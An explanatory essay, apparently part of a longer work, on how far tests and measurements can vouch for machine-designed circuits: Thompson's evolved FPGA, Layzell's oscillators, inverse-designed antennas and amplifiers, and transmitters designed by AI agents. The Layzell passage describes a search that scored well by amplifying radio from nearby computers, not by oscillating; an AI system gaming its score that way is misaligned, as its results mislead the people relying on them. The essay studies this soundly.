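*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Its output should hold steady at 5 V for one tone and 0 V for the other. The hardware was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and wiring users set by loading bits into its memory. Thompson limited the circuit to a 10 by 10 corner of cells, which takes 1,800 bits to configure.

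An engineer would normally time the input with a clock or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one period of the slower tone lasts 1 millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible with 100 cells.

A genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string into the chip, measured the resulting circuit and scored it. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, favoring those with high scores. No configuration can damage this chip, so the algorithm could try any string.

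For each score, the circuit received ten half-second bursts of sound-frequency signal, five of each tone in random order. An analog integrator added up the output voltage during each burst, giving a reading i. The score was

(1/10) · |k₁·(sum of i for 1 kHz) − k₂·(sum of i for 10 kHz)|.

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1 percent, but they were essential because they corrected for the integrator's slightly different response to the two frequencies. Without this correction, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small score, and the search got stuck there. Earlier experiments that recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1 had failed. Thompson stresses that the score has to reward very small improvements.

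The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 V. After 220 generations, the best one essentially copied its input. By generation 2,800, the best circuit did the task apart from rapid glitches during the 10 kHz tone, and the last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the program to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks at five seconds per circuit.

The score alone would have been a poor acceptance test, because it averages the output over half a second. A 1-microsecond spike to 0 V every 10 milliseconds lowers a 5 V average by only half a millivolt. Thompson also had an oscilloscope on the output throughout, and judged the final circuit perfect by eye.

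### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. That eliminated about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random, held each one's output at a constant 0 or 1, and left it that way if the score didn't fall. He could not hold the remaining 32 cells constant without making the circuit worse.

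Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. Holding one of these cells in the top left corner constant caused stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Another cell's output was not connected to anything, yet the circuit worked very badly without that cell. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

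A netlist of this circuit would not show that influence. A program that removes unused logic would delete the unconnected cells, and the result would pass an equivalence check, as the selector did after losing its protection against metastability. But Thompson's cells weren't working as logic gates. In earlier generations, the oscilloscope showed voltages between logic 0 and logic 1, which no digital designer would permit.

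### Another corner and other temperatures

Delays and capacitances vary slightly from chip to chip, so the evolved circuit might have depended on the particular silicon it evolved on. Thompson tested this by loading the final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, but another member of the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, but another member worked perfectly.

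The 1996 paper doesn't report testing the circuit on a second chip, although people often say it failed on one. Both regions were on the same chip and shared a power supply and temperature, so a second chip could well have been a harder test.

During the evolution, the chip's case was at about 31 ± 5 °C. At 31.2 °C, the output held steady at 5 V for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 V below 1.6 kHz, a good margin for both the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. At 43.0 °C, the output dropped to 0 V for a small fraction of the time during the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5 °C it occasionally jumped to 5 V during the 1 kHz tone. An ordinary commercial chip has to work from 0 to 70 °C.

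Re-evolving the circuit on every chip would deal with differences between chips, but slowly. A hundred generations of 50 circuits at five seconds each take about seven hours, so adapting 10,000 chips one after another would take nearly eight years.

Thompson planned instead to score each circuit on about ten FPGAs at once, taken from separate batches, held at different temperatures and run at a range of supply voltages. He noted that success wasn't certain, because no such setup can cover every combination. For example, if each of ten chips stays at its own temperature, the program tests only 10 of the 100 pairings of chip and temperature, and a circuit might rely on one chip being cold. The final test would also need chips that the search had never used, as with the random draws in the sizing programs.

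### Oscillators that received radio signals

Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors. He used a board with electronic switches that let a computer connect the transistors in any pattern. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports that 10 of 20 runs succeeded, with a frequency within 1 percent of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 mV.

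Even these circuits were fragile: replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent, so a 25 kHz oscillator might run at 17.5 kHz. When the researchers simulated a circuit with all the parasitic capacitance they expected, it didn't oscillate at all. The switches almost certainly played a part in how the real circuits behaved, but nobody could probe the circuitry inside them.

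Some of the other circuits also scored well, and these weren't oscillators. The score was

a + k·(f_min/f_max)·(f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the output's average amplitude, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The constant k sets the weight of the second part. Oscillation hardly ever arises by chance in a network of transistors, so Layzell had to reward amplitude even when the output was noise. That gave amplifiers an early advantage. The 20 readings took only 2 milliseconds, and some circuits earned high scores by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough for that long. On an oscilloscope, their outputs were only 10 to 50 mV and the frequency fluctuated rapidly.

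The board's copper tracks served as the antenna. They ended at an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 megohms, so even a very weak signal produced a voltage there. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone held a hand near the board.

Layzell had foreseen that circuits might pick up the hum of the 50 Hz mains supply, so the score ignored frequencies of 60 Hz or less, but the signals from the computers were above that limit.

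Other circuits depended on the laboratory in stranger ways. In an earlier experiment, some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through its 10-megohm input. This was easy to explain, since a SPICE simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope also worked. Some oscillators ran until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a neighboring workbench. After Layzell loaded the same configuration again, they worked with the iron on or off. But they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, so they probably depended on a charge left by the original sequence.

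These measurements were correct, and the output did have the right frequency for 2 milliseconds. But the measured system included the oscilloscope, the soldering iron and the computers as well as the circuit. A fair acceptance test would load the circuit from a cold start, on a second board with different transistors, inside a shielded box, and monitor it for minutes.

### Why a netlist cannot describe a radio circuit

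Electromagnetic effects were accidental in Layzell's circuits, but radio-frequency designers depend on them. Because of these effects, nobody can judge a radio-frequency circuit from its netlist.

A netlist treats each node as a single point with one voltage, which is accurate enough at low frequencies. A wire 0.1 mm long on a chip has an inductance of very roughly 0.1 nanohenry, which opposes current like a resistance of 0.0006 ohms at 1 MHz and about 150 ohms at 240 GHz. A 240 GHz signal has a wavelength of only about 0.6 mm in the glass that insulates a chip's wires, so the two ends of the wire are about a sixth of a cycle apart and can't be treated as a single point. At such frequencies, neighboring wires also couple and some of the power radiates away.

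Small errors matter because radio circuits use resonance. Suppose an inductor and a 20-femtofarad capacitance pass a 120 GHz signal between two amplifier stages. With a quality factor of 10, this network passes a band about 12 GHz wide. A few micrometers of wire can add a femtofarad, which lowers the resonant frequency by about 2.9 GHz and weakens the signal by 0.9 dB. In a chain with three such networks, the signal loses almost half its power.

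*From Prompt to Prototype* (Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a larger circuit, a satellite-navigation antenna and its amplifier that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 designed on a single circuit board. One is the choice of board material, which a netlist doesn't include. The agent first simulated the antenna on FR4, the ordinary board material, and found that it would radiate only 28 percent of its power. On a board made for high frequencies, the figure was 78 percent.

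In the second example, the simulation modeled a junction of copper lines as a crossing with four arms, but the agent's layout had a T with three. An automatic comparison of the layout with the simulated design covered all 75 nodes and 18 nets but didn't detect the difference, because both versions connect the same things. An engineer noticed it when looking at the layout.

Written tests can't measure whether a model handles any of this. *RF-Agent* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from seven radio textbooks. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 89.1 percent correctly, and 93.7 percent when it could look up passages from textbooks and papers. The questions contain no diagrams, and no model had to design a circuit. Language models wrote both the questions and the answer key, and the paper leaves expert evaluation of the models' reasoning to future work.

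### Searching metal shapes with a learned simulator

Designers use electromagnetic simulation to predict how a piece of metal will behave. The program divides the metal and the insulation around it into small cells and solves Maxwell's equations, the laws of electric and magnetic fields, across them. This produces a table of *S-parameters*, which give the strength and phase of the wave that leaves each port of the structure when a given wave enters any one of them. A structure with three ports has nine S-parameters at each frequency. A circuit simulator can then use the table in place of ideal components.

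These simulations are slow. On the workstation that Heinrichs and colleagues used, a circuit simulation took 2 to 3 seconds and a detailed electromagnetic simulation took 3 to 5 minutes. Designers therefore usually start with a familiar shape, such as a loop or a straight line, and adjust a few dimensions.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton starts from the required behavior and works backward to a design, a method called *inverse design* (Princeton University, 2025). In *Nature Communications* in 2024, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues applied it to metal structures with several ports and to whole integrated circuits, at frequencies up to the sub-terahertz range. The metal no longer has to follow a familiar pattern. In a related paper, *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta divide a surface into small pieces so that an optimizer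 can form almost any shape.

If the surface is a grid of 16 by 16 pixels, each with or without metal, there are 2^256 possible shapes, about 10^77. Simulating a shape takes minutes, which is too slow even for a search that tries only a tiny fraction of them. The group therefore trains a neural network on simulated examples to predict the S-parameters from the shape. Training sets for such networks range from about 10,000 simulations to more than a million. At four minutes each, 100,000 simulations would take one computer about nine months, but the trained network can predict the S-parameters of a new shape almost instantly. An optimizer, often a genetic algorithm like Thompson's, then changes pixels and keeps the shapes with the best predicted S-parameters.

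The network is accurate on average, but the optimizer tends to pick shapes whose loss the network underestimates. Suppose 10,000 candidate shapes all have an actual loss of 1.0 dB, and the network's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 dB. The lowest predicted loss will be about 0.2 dB, and the optimizer will choose that shape because of the prediction error. The group's conference abstract, *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits*, acknowledges that accurate predictors can be hard to train for such free-form shapes, but says the right modeling approach can solve the problem.

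Checking the winning design with a full electromagnetic simulation takes only minutes. This is output gating with the simulator as the check, and it removes the network's errors but not the simulator's. For example, two metal pixels that touch only at a corner might be connected in the simulation and separate on the chip, or the reverse.

Sengupta said that the system can make faulty arrangements as well as efficient ones, according to Wireless Design Online (2025), which adds that the system may invent elements that don't work. In The Engineer, he says there are "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct".

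### Designs that reached the bench

Researchers have measured several machine-designed circuits. A team at Chalmers University of Technology used a neural network and a genetic algorithm to design the pixelated metal that combines the outputs of the two transistors in a Doherty amplifier. This type of amplifier stays efficient when it transmits at less than full power. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* describes two prototypes that the team built and measured.

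*Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports measurements of a later design. Between 1.9 and 2.5 GHz, the amplifier converted 51 to 63 percent of its supply power into radio output at peak power, and 48 to 54 percent at a quarter of that power. These measurements are direct evidence that the shape works, but they come from a single prototype.

In *Inverse Design of Multilayered Pixelated mm-Wave Power Amplifiers*, Chenna and Hashemi (2026) went further and used an optimizer that took a few days to generate the complete core of an amplifier, including the transistors and several layers of metal. They also report measurements of fabricated chips, which work at around 100 GHz.

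So far, there is less measured evidence for circuits made by language-model agents. In *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent* (2025), an agent drew the ring of input and output connections around the edge of a mixed-signal chip. The team had the chip manufactured, and measurements confirmed that it functioned correctly. But two human designers had made the analog core, so the result is evidence about the agent's connections and provides little evidence about whether it can design an amplifier.

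In *TACS-RF*, Liang and Nagulu (2026) gave an agent a much harder job. Claude Opus 4.8 designed most of a 240 to 251 GHz transmitter in under a week, work they estimate would take a human team two to three months. They compare the result with two earlier transmitters.

| Transmitter | Frequency | Output power | Supply power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2012 | 229–251 GHz | 1–2 dBm | 0.29 W |
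| Published in 2016 | 234–261 GHz | 5.4–7.2 dBm | 0.38 W |
| Agent's design (simulated) | 240–251 GHz | 5.1–6.3 dBm | 0.36 W |

(An output of 6.3 dBm is about 4.3 milliwatts.) The agent's simulations were thorough by the standards of the previous section. They included electromagnetic models of the metal between the stages and parasitics extracted from the transistor layouts. Still, four or five slightly mistuned networks would lose about 4 dB, which is the design's lead over the older chip. The agent simulated the antenna separately, and a human designer still has to assemble the parts into one layout. Until then, no simulation can show whether the antenna disturbs the oscillator beside it, and Thompson found that kind of influence between unconnected cells.

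The navigation antenna of Heinrichs and colleagues also met its specification only in simulation, and its prototype had not yet been manufactured when they wrote.

Such circuits are hard to measure accurately because, at these frequencies, the probes, cables and contact pads absorb some of the signal. Like Layzell's oscilloscope, this equipment becomes part of the circuit, so engineers measure its loss separately and correct for it. If they overestimate the loss by 0.5 dB, they will credit the chip with 12 percent more power than it delivers.

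### From a few chips to the rest

Measuring a single chip is a very good way to find errors that every copy shares, such as device models that overstate the gain or a pixel corner that doesn't connect. Suppose the simulation predicts 6.3 dBm and copies normally vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3 dB. If one chip delivers 4.0 dBm, it is more than seven standard deviations away, so the prediction is wrong and a second measurement is unnecessary. The ring oscillator that Zhang and colleagues manufactured failed in this way, and their first chip was enough to expose the fault.

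A few samples give little information about errors that differ from chip to chip. If two chips are tested and both work, the failure rate could still be as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and if ten are tested and all work, it could be as high as 26 percent. The calculation is the same as for clean simulation runs.

Measured values carry more information than a count of passes. Suppose an amplifier has to deliver at least 5.0 dBm, and ten chips average 6.0 dBm with a standard deviation of 0.2 dB. Statisticians use a *tolerance limit*,

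average − K·(standard deviation),

where K depends on the number of samples. To be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of all chips lie above the limit, K is 3.98 for ten samples. That puts the limit at 5.2 dBm, so the ten chips do support the claim. With five chips and the same average and spread, K is 5.74, the limit drops to 4.85 dBm, and the claim fails.

This works only if the values are normally distributed and the measured quantity shows how close a circuit is to failing. Thompson's output voltage didn't show this, because it stayed at exactly 5 V until conditions changed too much. His frequency sweep was more useful because it showed how far the two test tones were from the frequencies where the output starts to change.

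The source of the samples also matters, because factories process wafers in batches and chips from the same batch resemble one another. Suppose an oscillator's frequency has a standard deviation of 3 percent between batches and 1 percent between chips within a batch. If ten chips from one batch are used to estimate the average frequency of all future production, the standard error is 3.0 percent, and measuring a thousand more from that batch would barely reduce it. Measuring one chip from each of ten batches reduces the standard error to 1.0 percent. Thompson was therefore right to want chips from separate batches, but research prototypes usually come from a single run.

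Companies can avoid some of this inference by testing every chip they sell. That covers the differences between chips, but production tests last seconds and usually cover only one or two temperatures. Engineers rely on a model to predict how a chip will behave over longer periods and at other temperatures. If the simulation of an ordinary amplifier agrees with measurements at −40, 27 and 125 °C, they have good reason to trust it at 60 °C, because they understand how the amplifier's transistors respond to heat. Nobody has such a model of Thompson's circuit, and the simulation of Layzell's oscillators was plainly wrong. Without a reliable model, measurements of a circuit at three temperatures are evidence only of how it behaves at those temperatures.

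### Years of use

Chips also change as they age. When a transistor stays switched on for a long time, especially in a hot chip, charge gets trapped in the insulation under its gate and shifts its threshold voltage. Fast electrons damage the same insulation in transistors that carry current at a high voltage, like those in power amplifiers. Current also slowly moves the metal in narrow connections, such as the overloaded vias in the previous section.

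In analog circuits, uneven aging often does more harm than uniform aging. Suppose a comparator is allowed an offset of up to 25 mV, and a new one passes with 15 mV. In use, one of its two input transistors is on most of the time, and that transistor's threshold shifts by 5 mV in the first 1,000 hours. If the shift grows with the fifth root of time, which is a plausible rate, it reaches about 12 mV after ten years. The offset may then be 27 mV, and the comparator would fail even though every measurement on the first day was correct.

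Nobody can wait ten years for an acceptance test, so manufacturers age sample chips in an oven. The usual formula for how much faster they age is

exp[(E/k)·(1/T_use − 1/T_oven)],

where the temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an activation energy that differs between kinds of damage. With E = 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 125 °C correspond to about nine years at 55 °C. With E = 0.5, they correspond to two and a half. The oven test therefore depends on knowing which kind of damage will end the circuit's life.

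Liang and Nagulu had their agent check that the voltages on every transistor stay within the manufacturer's safe limits across the whole tuning range. Staying within those limits should prevent immediate damage and probably slows aging, but the check doesn't predict how far the output power or frequency will drift in five years.

An evolved circuit would be even harder to test in an oven. Thompson's circuit already made mistakes at 43 °C, so it would probably not work at all at 125 °C. Its transistors would then be at different voltages during the test than in normal use, and they would age differently.
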